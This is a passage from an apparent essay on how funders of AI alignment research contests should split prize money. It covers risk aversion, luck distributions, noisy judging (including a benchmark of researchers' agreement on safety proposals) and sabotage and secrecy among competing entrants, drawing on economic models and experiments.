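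| $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 | 138 | 120 | 101 | 89 |
| Five prizes of $20,000 | 124 | 96 | 70 | 56 |

The 60/30/10 split does at least as well as a single prize unless entrants are completely indifferent to risk, and even then it does only 11% worse. Five equal prizes are much riskier for the funder because they work well only if the entrants are poor.

These figures depend on how luck is distributed. Kalra and Shi also consider uniform luck, where every size of lucky or unlucky break, up to some limit, is equally likely. Extra effort then changes only a person's chances of coming first and last, so a single prize draws the most effort however many people compete and however risk-averse they are, provided they enter.

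Kalra and Shi find that in the logistic case, when the firm's budget is too small to bring every contestant in, it may have to pay more than half of the contestants. They also find, in a result they call counterintuitive, that the firm should pay fewer winners when luck matters more. People then work less for the same expected reward, so taking part is more attractive and the firm has less need to tempt them.

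The results so far assume that working harder doesn't change how much a person values money. Drugov and Ryvkin (2021) drop that assumption in *Optimal prizes in tournaments under nonseparable preferences*. They find that if working harder makes a person value money more, the sponsor should share prizes more widely still, in some cases paying even the person who comes last. This applies to a researcher who pays rent and computing bills out of savings, since every extra week of work leaves them poorer and makes a small payment matter more. If working harder makes a person value money less, last place should again get nothing, but I don't expect that to be common among people working unpaid.

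### When a serious attempt takes months

In some contests, an entry must reach a minimum to win anything, either because the rules set one or because an entry that took less than months of work isn't worth submitting. Megidish and Sela study this case in *Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints*. In their model, entrants know their own ability but not their rivals'. If the minimum is high enough, dividing the money equally among everyone who reaches it produces more total effort and a better top entry than a single prize does.

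The earlier example had ten risk-neutral potential entrants, with linear costs and abilities from 0 to 1. Suppose the purse is $100,000 and reaching the minimum would cost the ablest possible person $60,000. With a single prize, people of ability below about 0.95 stay out, because the least able person who enters can win only if nobody else does. The funder then has a 60% chance of getting no entry. If qualifiers share the purse, people of ability about 0.90 and above enter, and the chance of no entry falls to 37%. Nobody does more than the minimum when the purse is shared, but expected total effort is about 50% higher than with a single prize and the expected best entry is about 22% higher, counting an empty contest as zero.

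The result reverses when the minimum standard is low. If reaching it costs the most able person only $10,000, nobody does more than $10,000 worth of work when the prize money is shared equally, and the expected best entry is more than four times as good under a single prize. Equal shares therefore suit contests with a demanding standard that the funder can check, and would be a poor choice where anyone can qualify with an essay written in a weekend.

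Ghosh and Kleinberg's *Behavioral Mechanism Design* also gives the best number of equal prizes when people decide only whether to enter. If taking part costs everyone the same, that number is somewhat below the budget divided by the cost, so somewhat below twenty for a $100,000 purse and a $5,000 cost. When costs differ from person to person, the best schedule is hard to find, but a single prize still yields a top entry at least a third as good, on average, as the best any schedule could produce. This guarantee is useful to a funder who knows nothing about the entrants, but it is a weak reason to choose a single prize because up to two thirds of the quality could be lost.

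### Why more entrants may not help

Offering more prizes attracts more entrants, who reduce one another's chances of winning. Suppose everyone has square-root utility, no other money and an entry cost of $1,000. A single $100,000 prize then supports ten entrants. Splitting the same money into five equal prizes supports 22, and splitting it into ten supports 31. Ten times as many prizes therefore bring in only about three times as many people, and each prize is a tenth of the size.

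A large field can also make entrants give up sooner. In *Search Contests*, by Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), entrants pay for each new attempt and decide when to stop and submit. An extra rival gives them a reason to hold out for something better, but also makes further attempts less likely to win. In large fields the second effect is stronger, so entrants accept weaker results.

A strong favourite also deters people from entering. To the newcomer described earlier, with square-root utility and no other money, a chance at the single prize is worth $2.50. The 60/30/10 split raises that to $20 and ten equal prizes raise it to $100, but even $100 would not pay for a day's work. A funder who wants newcomers would do better to run a separate contest for them than to flatten the prizes in one that an expert is likely to win. The prize schedule also affects the favourite's effort. *Player strength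 and effort in contests* shows that stronger players work harder than weaker ones when only the winner is paid, but less hard than weaker ones when everyone except the last is paid.

Some people want the large prize because they overestimate their chances. An entrant who has a 10% chance of winning but believes it is 30% values the single prize at $9,000 instead of $1,000, under the same assumptions as before. A winner-take-all contest therefore tends to attract overconfident people along with able ones. Overconfidence can make their entries either bolder or more cautious. In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), people who think they are slightly better than their rival choose a risky approach, while those who think they are far better play safe to protect their supposed lead.

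Others enter for the prestige. If winning would bring a job offer or a reputation, the cash is only part of the reward, and one well-known first prize may carry more prestige than five equal prizes. This mostly helps people who can support themselves while they wait for a job offer.

### When several funders want the same people

A researcher with one free month can enter only one serious contest, so funders compete with each other for entrants. Azmat and Möller (2009), in *Competition among contests*, find that flatter prizes attract more people when results depend strongly on effort. This is probably because a large first prize then makes entrants work so hard that the effort uses up most of what they hoped to gain, while flatter prizes let them keep more of it. When results are mostly luck, entrants don't work as hard to win, and flatter prizes lose this advantage. A funder who wants as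 many participants as possible should therefore offer several prizes only if results depend enough on effort.

A funder who wants to maximize total effort should do the opposite and give the whole budget to the winner. In the working-paper version, Azmat and Möller's *Competition amongst Contests*, such funders do this even though they are competing for entrants. In a 2025 model, winner-take-all is a dominant choice, meaning it serves a funder best whatever prize schedules the others offer. Other models reach different answers, depending on what they assume about entry and effort.

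The dominance result shows that competition between funders does not necessarily push them towards sharing prizes. It is weaker evidence about alignment prizes, because a researcher who dislikes every contest on offer can take a salaried job instead. If every funder runs a winner-take-all contest, people without savings have no contest they can afford to enter, and no funder can tell from its own results who is missing.

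### Bringing people in while keeping a large first prize

Kalra and Shi consider contests in which luck is uniformly distributed. When a single prize would keep some people from entering, they recommend a large reward for the winner to motivate effort and small rewards for many others, just large enough to get everyone to enter.

Suppose a funder pays $2,000 to each of ten finalists and keeps $80,000 for the winner. A finalist with no other money values this at about $4,700, compared with $1,000 for the single prize of $100,000, so the researcher who wanted $4,500 for the month now enters. The 60/30/10 split, worth $2,700 to this person, would not have been enough. But in the logistic case, the finalist payments cut the reward for extra effort by about a quarter for someone with no other money and about a sixth for someone with savings, partly because the prize is smaller and partly because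 losing is less painful.

To choose finalists, the funder could ask for a short outline and pay the ten most promising people to continue, which amounts to a small grant round with a prize at the end. The funder would again have to predict who will succeed, but a wrong guess costs only $2,000, and the funder can let people who aren't chosen compete unpaid.

When people stay out because they can't cover the expenses of entering, paying those expenses costs less than raising everyone's reward. Computing credits granted at the start would let the researcher who could not find $2,000 enter, whereas a cash refund after the judging would come too late. The credits are also of little use to someone who doesn't intend to do the work.

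In a long contest, the funder can also pay part of the money early. A progress prize is a smaller prize for a partial advance, paid while the larger one remains unclaimed. In a three-month contest, a funder might pay $5,000 to each of the four best reports after the first month and keep $80,000 for the end. An entrant then needs savings for one month before the first chance of payment, and someone who turns out to be far behind can stop without spending two more months on the contest. But if the funder publishes the early ranking, a clear leader may discourage the others from continuing. The funder could instead tell each entrant only whether they have won a progress prize, although the winners may well announce it themselves.

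## How luck, noisy judging and the search for ideas change the answer

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, whoever works hardest wins. Research is less predictable, because a month of careful work can lead nowhere and a judge can misread a good proposal. In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen studied contests in which a person's result is effort plus luck.

In their simplest case, two equally able people each choose how hard to work before they know their luck, and the better result takes the larger prize. Each works up to the point where

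prize spread × rise in the chance of winning from a little more effort = cost of that effort.

Suppose the winner gets $100,000, the loser gets nothing, and another hour of work raises the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. That hour is worth $100. If the money is split 70/30 instead, the spread between the two prizes is $40,000, so the hour is worth $40. Giving both people an extra $5,000 would not change how hard they work, because the spread would stay the same. If luck makes results vary twice as widely, the hour adds only 0.05 percentage points, and the funder needs twice the spread to get the same effort.

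In this model, entrants of equal ability all work equally hard. For a given number of entrants, the prize schedule that draws the most total effort therefore also produces the best entry, so a funder doesn't have to choose between the two goals, as it does when entrants differ in ability.

### The shape of luck

With more than two entrants, extra effort changes the chance of finishing in each place. Drugov and Ryvkin's *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, from 2020, shows that the best schedule depends on the failure rate of luck. This is the rate at which luck runs out at a given level, among people who have had at least that much. As Ryvkin and Wu restate the result, if a budget V pays r equal prizes to n entrants who are indifferent to risk, the reward for a little more effort is

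(V/n) × the average failure rate at the luck of the person who just misses a prize.

Adding prizes moves that person down the ranking, to a lower level of luck. A single prize is therefore best if the failure rate rises with luck. If the failure rate falls with luck, the sponsor should split the prize money equally among everyone except the person who comes last.

Exponentially distributed luck is the dividing case. Its failure rate is a constant λ, so someone who has been very lucky is as likely to get a little more luck as someone who has had none. Each extra unit of effort then raises the chance of finishing in the top r by rλ/n. Each place above last therefore becomes more likely by λ/n, and last place becomes less likely by (n − 1)λ/n. With ten entrants and a λ of 0.01 per hour, an extra hour adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of each of the top nine places. That hour adds $100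 to the entrant's expected prize, however the funder divides $100,000 among those places.

A bell curve has a thinner tail than this, so the leaders finish close together and a little more effort is often enough to overtake one of them. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, which economists use to describe large fortunes, the luckiest entrant is usually so far ahead that an extra hour of work makes no difference. The unluckiest entrants are close together, so the extra hour mostly helps people escape last place. The next table applies the formula to ten equal entrants, with the single prize set at 100 in each column. In the Pareto column, the chance of having luck of at least x is 1/x².

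| Reward for a little extra effort | Uniform luck | Logistic luck (a bell curve) | Exponential luck | Pareto luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 | 60 | 89 | 100 | 124 |
| Five prizes of $20,000 | 20 | 56 | 100 | 180 |
| Nine prizes of $11,111 | 11 | 11 | 100 | 235 |

According to Ryvkin and Wu, loss aversion favours more sharing of the prize money whatever the distribution of luck. But in the two extreme cases the best schedule stays the same: a single prize with uniform luck, and equal prizes for everyone but the last-placed entrant with Pareto luck.

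A funder who doesn't know which column applies could choose the schedule with the best guaranteed result. For three entrants, *Robust Tournaments* (2025) finds that this schedule pays each place more than the next, although a single prize also does fairly well. A funder who also sets a minimum standard should make it highest when there is one prize. Drugov and colleagues find that the best standard falls or stays the same as the number of equal prizes grows, because the incentives shift from the top of the ranking towards the middle.

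### Which kind of luck alignment ideas have

A few ideas in any field turn out to be worth far more than the rest. Whether this apparent heavy tail is a reason to spread the money depends on how effort combines with luck. The table assumes that an hour of work adds the same amount to a brilliant idea as to a dull one. In research, effort probably multiplies luck instead, so a month spent developing an idea that is ten times as good produces about ten times as much value.

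The best prize schedule changes if luck multiplies the effect of effort instead of adding to it. Because a contest only ranks the results, it can be analysed using their logarithms, which keep the same ranking and turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of Pareto luck follows the exponential distribution, so every schedule that leaves last place unpaid again gives the same incentive. If luck is instead lognormal, a skewed distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve, a single prize is best. Very unequal ideas therefore don't by themselves justify spreading the prizes. Effort seems more likely to add to luck than to multiply it in work such as checking a dataset or explaining a result clearly, which improves good and poor entries by similar amounts.

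Whether a single prize is best also depends on what entrants believe about the judging. In a 2017 paper on innovation tournaments, Ales, Cho and Körpeoğlu find that a single award is best in many practical situations, especially when entrants think that unusually good and unusually bad evaluations are equally likely. It may not be best when entrants think it very likely that only a few people will get a high evaluation, as they might in an open call judged by famous researchers.

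Luck in research and luck in judging have the same effect on an entrant's incentives but different effects on the funder. The funder can use a discovery even if it was lucky, whereas a lucky score sends the money to the wrong person. A funder should therefore pay to reduce luck in judging but welcome luck in research, since the best entry in a larger field is luckier.

### Research as repeated attempts

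Some models treat research as a series of attempts, each with a random result. In Curtis Taylor's 1995 model, firms pay for each attempt and compete with their best result at a deadline. Taylor concluded that sponsors should limit entry, because firms in a crowded contest have less reason to keep trying. Fullerton and McAfee found in 1999 that the best number of entrants for many research contests is two.

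If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, an entrant who makes z of a contest's Z attempts wins with probability z/Z. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and the only prize is $100,000. In equilibrium, equal entrants behave as follows.

| Entrants | Attempts by each | Attempts in total | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | $25,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | $1,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 98 | $40 |

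In Fullerton and McAfee's model, the sponsor can charge an entry fee to take back the entrants' expected profit. It then pays, in effect, only for the attempts and each entrant's startup cost, and total startup costs are lowest with two entrants. An alignment funder could hardly charge researchers $25,000 to enter. Without the fee, the same money buys 50 attempts from two entrants or 90 from ten. If each entrant's startup cost is $1,000, the contest can support at most ten entrants.

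The extra attempts are worth much more when ideas are very unequal in quality. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, going from 50 attempts to 90 raises the expected best result from 98.0 to 98.9. With the Pareto distribution from the earlier table, the same increase in attempts raises it by about 34%. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove a stronger result, that for a field of any size, a larger one is better if the distribution has a heavy enough tail. Terwiesch and Xu argued in 2008 that open entry can be worthwhile because a larger group produces more varied solutions, which may outweigh the fall in each person's effort.

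The prize schedule also affects the number of attempts. If the purse would pay for A attempts, r equal prizes for n entrants produce

A × [(n − r)/r] × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1)]

attempts in total. With ten entrants and A = 100, a single prize produces 90 attempts, five equal prizes produce 65 and nine produce only 21. The 60/30/10 split produces 84. These numbers are the same for every distribution of idea quality, because the contest depends only on the order of the attempts. When effort means making more attempts, then, a heavy tail of ideas gives no reason to flatten the prizes, though the tiered schedule loses very little.

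Theorists disagree about how to divide prize money when each person can make only one attempt. *Crowdsearch* contrasts Ghosh and Kleinberg's case for equal prizes with a 2017 result by Sarne and Lepioshkin, in which a single prize attracts the most entrants. If nobody knows how good an idea is before developing it, ten equal entrants each expect a tenth of the purse, however it is divided, as long as all of it is paid out. In that case, a single prize has an advantage when turnout is uncertain, because it pays out the whole purse even if only one person enters. If the purse were split into ten equal prizes and only three people entered, seven prizes would go unpaid.

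### Getting people to try different approaches

Ninety attempts at the same idea are worth less than ninety attempts at different ideas. Letina and Schmutzler's *Inducing Variety* (2019) models this problem by assuming that the quality of an innovation depends on the approach and that nobody knows in advance which approach is best.

Suppose the possible approaches lie on a line from 0 to 1, the best one is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and the entrant who lands closest wins a fixed prize. Two entrants will both choose the middle, because one who moved to 0.25 would win only if the best approach lay below 0.375, and their chance of winning would drop from 50% to 37.5%. But the funder would prefer them at 0.25 and 0.75, which would halve the average distance between the best approach and the nearest entry. Letina and Schmutzler propose paying the winner a high price if their innovation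 is much better than the rival's and a low price otherwise, which gives entrants a reason to move apart.

With more entrants, a single fixed prize can produce variety by itself. Suppose ten people choose among three approaches, which have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the right one. Entries using the right approach beat all the others, and the judges otherwise rank at random. With a single prize, six people choose the first approach, three the second and one the third. Each has a 10% chance of winning, and switching would lower it. If the prize money is split 60/30/10, the third approach is no longer worth trying, because the one person using it would win only $60,000 if it were right. Seven people choose the first approach and three the second. With five equal prizes, all ten choose the first, because each has a 50% chance of a prize and switching to the second would cut that to 35%.

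Somebody therefore works on the right approach 100% of the time with one prize, 90% with the tiered schedule and 60% with five equal prizes. This is a strong argument against flat schedules for open-ended research, provided entrants trust the judges to recognise the right approach when it is unpopular. If they expect the judges to prefer the fashionable approach, a single prize encourages everyone to choose it. A funder who already knows the main approaches can avoid the problem by offering a separate prize for each.

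### Problems that may have no solution

Some alignment problems may be impossible to solve, at least as the funder has posed them, so each failure makes everyone less hopeful. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) ask how to divide a prize for such a problem when the funder needs only one solution. They show that sharing the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by a deadline, while keeping early successes secret, can do better than a public race, in which the first person to succeed takes the whole prize and the funder announces the success at once.

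Their two-period example shows why. In dollars, the prize is $100,000 and a month's work costs each of two researchers $10,000. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each month of work has a 50% chance of solving it. Both researchers work in the first month under any of the rules.

If both fail in the first month of a public race, each learns that the other failed, and the chance that the problem is solvable drops to 20%. A solution in the second month would earn $75,000 on average, allowing for a tie. Another month is therefore worth 20% × 50% × $75,000 = $7,500. This is less than it costs, so both give up.

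Under secret sharing, a researcher who has failed doesn't know how the rival did. There is a one-in-six chance that the rival has succeeded, in which case the problem is certainly solvable and another month is worth $25,000, from a 50% chance of half the prize. If the rival has also failed, the month is worth $7,500 as before. The average is about $10,400, so if both researchers have failed, both continue. The chance that somebody solves the problem rises from 37.5% to 46.9%.

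Secrecy and sharing each fail on their own. If the funder keeps successes secret but pays only the first, a researcher whose rival has already succeeded can win nothing, so the second month is worth five sixths of $7,500, or $6,250. If the funder shares the prize but announces successes, two researchers who have both failed know it and value another month at $7,500. Secrecy keeps researchers hopeful when nobody has succeeded, which is the only situation that matters to the funder, and sharing lets them still gain if a rival has succeeded.

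The full model by Halac and colleagues has continuous time and any number of entrants. With two entrants, they find that sharing the prize and keeping successes secret beats the race exactly when an entrant who knew the rival had succeeded would still work for half the prize. With more entrants, it is enough that an entrant would still work for an equal share after all the others had succeeded. Large prizes and attempts that take little work therefore favour sharing, while a prize barely worth the work favours the race. In between, the funder should share the prize but announce when so many people have succeeded that a further share would no longer be worth working for.

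The improvement can be small. In one of the paper's examples, with a 95% chance that the problem is solvable, secret sharing among three people raises the chance of a solution from about 93% to just under 95%. Secret sharing doesn't help if everyone knows that the problem is solvable, or if one person's failure gives no evidence about whether another's approach will work. The method suits a conjecture that several people are attacking in similar ways, but is a poor fit for a broad call for safety plans. It also requires the funder to keep a solution secret while others spend months finding it again.

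### How well researchers judge alignment proposals

Secret sharing needs a clear test of success, which research proposals lack. The best recent measurement of how much judges disagree about proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety used a scale of 1 to 5 to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs who discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

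Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time, barely more often than chance would predict. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. For the final 92 pairs, they also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, and agreement reached an estimated 77%.

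Prize judges would probably do better than the researchers in some ways. The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, and a reader of the post announcing *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The proposals also all came from one AI system that had already filtered out its weaker ideas, whereas an open contest attracts some entries that anyone would reject. But judges choosing a winner from a shortlist face the same difficulty as the researchers, and they cannot skip the close decisions. The 77% figure therefore seems optimistic for the choice between first and second place.

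AI models do not yet solve the problem of noisy judging. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals in pairs and when scoring them individually.

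Suppose two judges each prefer the better of two entries with probability a, and make their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 68% agreement means that each judge is right 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. Now suppose one of these judges ranks ten entries, where one is better than the other nine and those nine are equally good. In a simple model, each entry's chance of coming first is proportional to its weight, which is 4 for the best entry and 1 for each of the others. The best entry then comes first with probability 4/(4 + 9), or 31%. Repeating the calculation for the lower places gives its author's expected winnings.

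| Two judges agree | Each prefers the better entry | One prize of $100,000 | $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 | Five prizes of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 87% | $42,100 | $34,600 | $19,300 |
| 68% | 80% | $30,800 | $27,100 | $18,000 |
| 53% | 62% | $15,500 | $15,000 | $13,300 |
| 50% | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Even at 77% agreement, the best entry wins first prize less than half the time. At 53%, luck mostly decides who wins a single prize. Most researchers would surely prefer the 60/30/10 split in that case, because it would reduce the expected winnings of the best entry's author by only about $500 and raise their chance of winning something from 15% to 43%.

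Noisy judging does not by itself make a flatter schedule draw more effort. Doubling the spread of the judges' errors halves the reward for effort under every schedule, so the schedules' ranking by effort stays the same. Only the shape of the error distribution can change that ranking, and average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 are unlikely to have a heavy tail. The reasons to split a noisily judged prize are that entrants dislike risk and that the funder wants to recognise good work that the judges happened to rank second or third.

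A funder can also buy better judging. Averaging the scores of four judges halves the spread of their independent errors. In the 68% case, this turns odds of four to one into roughly sixteen to one and raises the best entry's chance of coming first from 31% to about 64%. If each judge spends three hours on each of ten entries at $100 an hour, the three extra judges cost $9,000. Taking that money from the prize reduces it by 9% but nearly doubles the reward for effort if judging is the only source of luck.

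Averaging judges' scores reduces only the mistakes they make independently. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, a kind of mistake that more judges would help to correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A larger panel would average those views, but if most of the field shares a mistaken belief about which methods will work, most of the panel probably will too.

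## How large prize gaps encourage sabotage and secrecy

An entrant in a contest for rank can gain by improving their own entry or by sabotage, which means using time or resources to make a rival's entry worse. A wider gap between prizes strengthens the incentive to do both. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) made this argument about firms. Where pay depends on comparisons between workers, narrower pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour, so some narrowing is efficient.

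### Two rivals

Take two equally able people whose results are effort plus luck. Each works e hours and destroys s hours' worth of the other's work. One more hour of either adds an hour to the lead over the rival, so both raise the chance of winning by the same amount, g. Suppose effort costs ce²/2 and sabotage costs kcs²/2, which makes sabotage k times as costly as the same amount of effort. Each person carries on with both until

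g × prize spread = ce = kcs.

A wider prize spread therefore raises both effort and sabotage. Sabotage is always 1/k of effort, and the funder gets e(1 − 1/k) hours of useful work from each person.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an hour's lead raises the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, and let c be $0.50, so the hundredth hour of work costs $50. Each person then works 200 hours for a single prize of $100,000, or 80 hours if the money is split 70/30. The table shows how much of that work remains.

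| Useful work from each person | One prize of $100,000 | $70,000 and $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 200 hours | 80 hours |
| Sabotage four times as costly as effort | 150 hours | 60 hours |
| Sabotage 1.5 times as costly | 67 hours | 27 hours |
| Sabotage as cheap as effort | 0 hours | 0 hours |

Under these assumptions, sabotage destroys the same share of the work under both schedules, so a funder with a fixed purse still gets more from the single prize unless sabotage is as easy as useful work. Lazear's case for narrower gaps is stronger for an employer, who has to compensate people for everything they do, including sabotage. If an hour of useful work is worth v to the employer, the best reward for an hour's lead is v when sabotage is impossible and v(k − 1)/(k + 1) when it is possible, which is 40% lower at k = 4.

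A funder with a fixed purse has a reason to narrow the prize gap if entrants are reluctant to harm each other. Suppose each would give up $2,000 to avoid harming a colleague. When sabotage is 1.5 times as hard as useful work, it gains each entrant about $6,700 under the single prize but only about $1,100 under the split, after counting the trouble it takes. So they sabotage each other only under the single prize, and the split now produces more useful work, 80 hours each compared with 67. When sabotage is four times as hard as useful work, the single prize still produces more, 150 hours each compared with 80. The argument for a narrower gap therefore depends on sabotage being easy, and some kinds are very easy.

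### Help that people stop giving

A larger prize gap also makes it more expensive to help a rival. An entrant who saves the rival an hour of work gives up an hour's lead, which in the example is worth $100 under the single prize and $40 under the split. Suppose one entrant has written a tool that would save the other 30 hours. Sharing it would cost that entrant $3,000 in expected prize money under the single prize and $1,200 under the split. If sharing would also bring the entrant $2,000 worth of feedback, goodwill and credit, they would share the tool under the split but keep it private under the single prize.

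Withholding information takes no effort, breaks no rule and probably troubles few consciences, so it is likely to be much more common than active harm. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, describes a study by Drago and Garvey, who found that Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. The survey also cites a press report that Microsoft employees, who were ranked against one another, kept information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead in the rankings.

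### Why a few leading teams are the dangerous case

In a contest among fifty equal entrants, an entrant who sabotages one rival helps the other 48 rivals as much as themselves. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Taking an hour of work from one rival helps the saboteur against that rival only, so it helps 1/49 as much as an extra hour of the saboteur's own work, which helps against all 49.

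If the difficulty of sabotage depends on the total harm a person does, and sabotage is four times as hard as productive work, then sabotage destroys 25% of the work in a contest between two people. The share falls to 12.5% with three people, about 3% with ten and 0.5% with fifty. Having more contestants gives less protection if a small harm to each rival takes almost no effort, as with one unfair comment on every competing proposal.

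Having many entrants does little to reduce sabotage if only a few of them can win. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that an entrant who believes one rival will beat all the others has no reason to sabotage anyone else. Two strong teams in a field of fifty therefore have nearly the same incentive to sabotage each other as they would if they were the only entrants, and the strongest team faces the greatest risk. In some models, the most able people stay out because they expect to be targeted. In others, they hold back in the early rounds to avoid showing a lead.

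Having many entrants also gives no protection against secrecy. Someone who withholds a tool from all 49 rivals improves their own rank exactly as much as if they had worked the extra hours the tool would have saved each rival. In *How many winners are good to have?*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) found that the number of entrants had almost no effect on behaviour in their experiments. Chowdhury and Gürtler attribute this to the design, in which each act of sabotage lowered every opponent's output.

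Funders cannot easily remove secrecy by dividing the money differently. However rank prizes are split, moving ahead of everyone and holding everyone else back have the same effect on an entrant's place, so a funder cannot reward one without rewarding the other. In the earlier case of ten equal entrants whose luck follows a bell curve, the 60/30/10 split reduces the rewards for secrecy and effort by 11% each.

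Flatter prize schedules change whom entrants have reason to sabotage. If everyone except the last-placed entrant wins a prize, people who fear coming last gain most by sabotaging a weak rival, and the strongest can take part safely. In 2015, Chowdhury and Gürtler still listed contests with several prizes as a gap in the theory of sabotage. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024) have since found, in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, that several prizes can be better than winner-take-all at picking out the most able people. This may matter to a funder who wants to identify talent as well as buy research.

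### Sabotage in the laboratory

People hide sabotage, so nearly all direct measurements of it come from experiments. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), 336 students played 30 rounds in groups of four. In the main design, one student set the prizes, choosing a gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes of 0 to 192 units of the experiment's currency, in steps of 48. The other three each chose how much effort to put into raising their own output and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Luck then raised or lowered output by up to 60 units. Sabotage was 3.5 times as costly as the same amount of effort, and the cost of each rose with the square of the amount.

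A wider prize gap raised both effort and sabotage, as Lazear's model predicts, but by less than half the predicted amount. The next table compares results under the largest gap and under equal pay.

| Effect of the largest prize gap, per person | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +56 | +21 |
| Sabotage of each rival | +16 | +8 |
| Output after sabotage | +24 | +5 |

Each student lost about 16 units to extra sabotage by two rivals, cancelling roughly three quarters of the extra effort. The remaining gain of about 5 units could be due to chance. Increasing the total purse without changing the gap raised effort by about 9 units and did not change sabotage. This suggests that a larger purse may be a safer way to get more work than a wider gap, at least for a funder whose budget is not fixed.

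When the instructions called the destructive choice "sabotage" instead of using the neutral words of most sessions, its average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1, though the evidence for this drop is fairly weak. When all four students could exchange messages, sabotage fell to 4.4 and average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7, mostly because groups agreed on high equal pay in return for hard work. But the effect of messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when students had no future rounds with the group to consider. The last round is a closer match for an anonymous newcomer who enters once than for alignment researchers who expect to meet again as colleagues, reviewers and employers.

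*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) studied a subtler kind of harm, using real work. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand, then counted one another's envelopes and rated their quality. Some earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output, as counted by the experimenter. A third group had the same pay and bonus, but both depended on an average count that included the seven rivals' reports, so students could hurt a rival by underreporting. A postal worker independently counted and rated all the envelopes.

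| Average per student | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate only | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, experimenter decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, rivals' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when an outsider judged the work, but lowered it below the piece-rate level when rivals helped judge. The rivals didn't destroy any envelopes. In the third group, only 60% of the students expected their colleagues to report their output correctly, and the fall in quality-adjusted output disappears once the analysis accounts for this expectation. Their fears were reasonable, since rivals especially undercounted the most productive students and nine times reported somebody's output as zero. Even when the reports didn't affect pay, students competing for the bonus marked each other down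 by nearly one envelope, though that difference is only marginally significant.

An alignment contest that asks entrants to score one another would save on judges but would have this problem. A panel drawn from a small field may have it too, if some judges have competing research agendas. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, which makes a biased low score harder to tell from an honest one.

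Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from sport, where referees record the sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues add that an analysis of this kind of change found no net effect on scoring. In 2009, judo officials began letting each fighter commit one defensive offence, a form of sabotage, without penalty, and such offences increased. These cases show that people respond to incentives for sabotage, but they are a poor guide to how often researchers would do it, because footballers and judo fighters meet face to face under rules that allow for some fouling.

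### How scientists share credit, and what they hide

Science already has a prize gap, because the first team to publish a discovery gets more of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this gap with the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit a structure there some months before the public can see it, so Hill and Stein could find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had independently finished the same structure before any of them knew the outcome.

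The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. If the two papers' citations were a prize, they would be split roughly 56/44, which is far from winner-take-all. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey expected a much steeper split of about 71/29, with the loser getting 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

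Structural biology is secretive even though it divides credit fairly evenly. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate a finding before a journal publishes it. Hill and Stein also note that scientists preferred to delay releasing their data for as long as possible to keep a competitive advantage, which prompted a change in the disclosure rules in 1998. Historians of the field offer another explanation, that a structure is expensive to solve and easy to imitate afterwards. Still, people act on how large they believe the gap between winners and runners-up to be, so a funder who pays runners-up well should probably tell entrants this and publish what runners-up received in past rounds.

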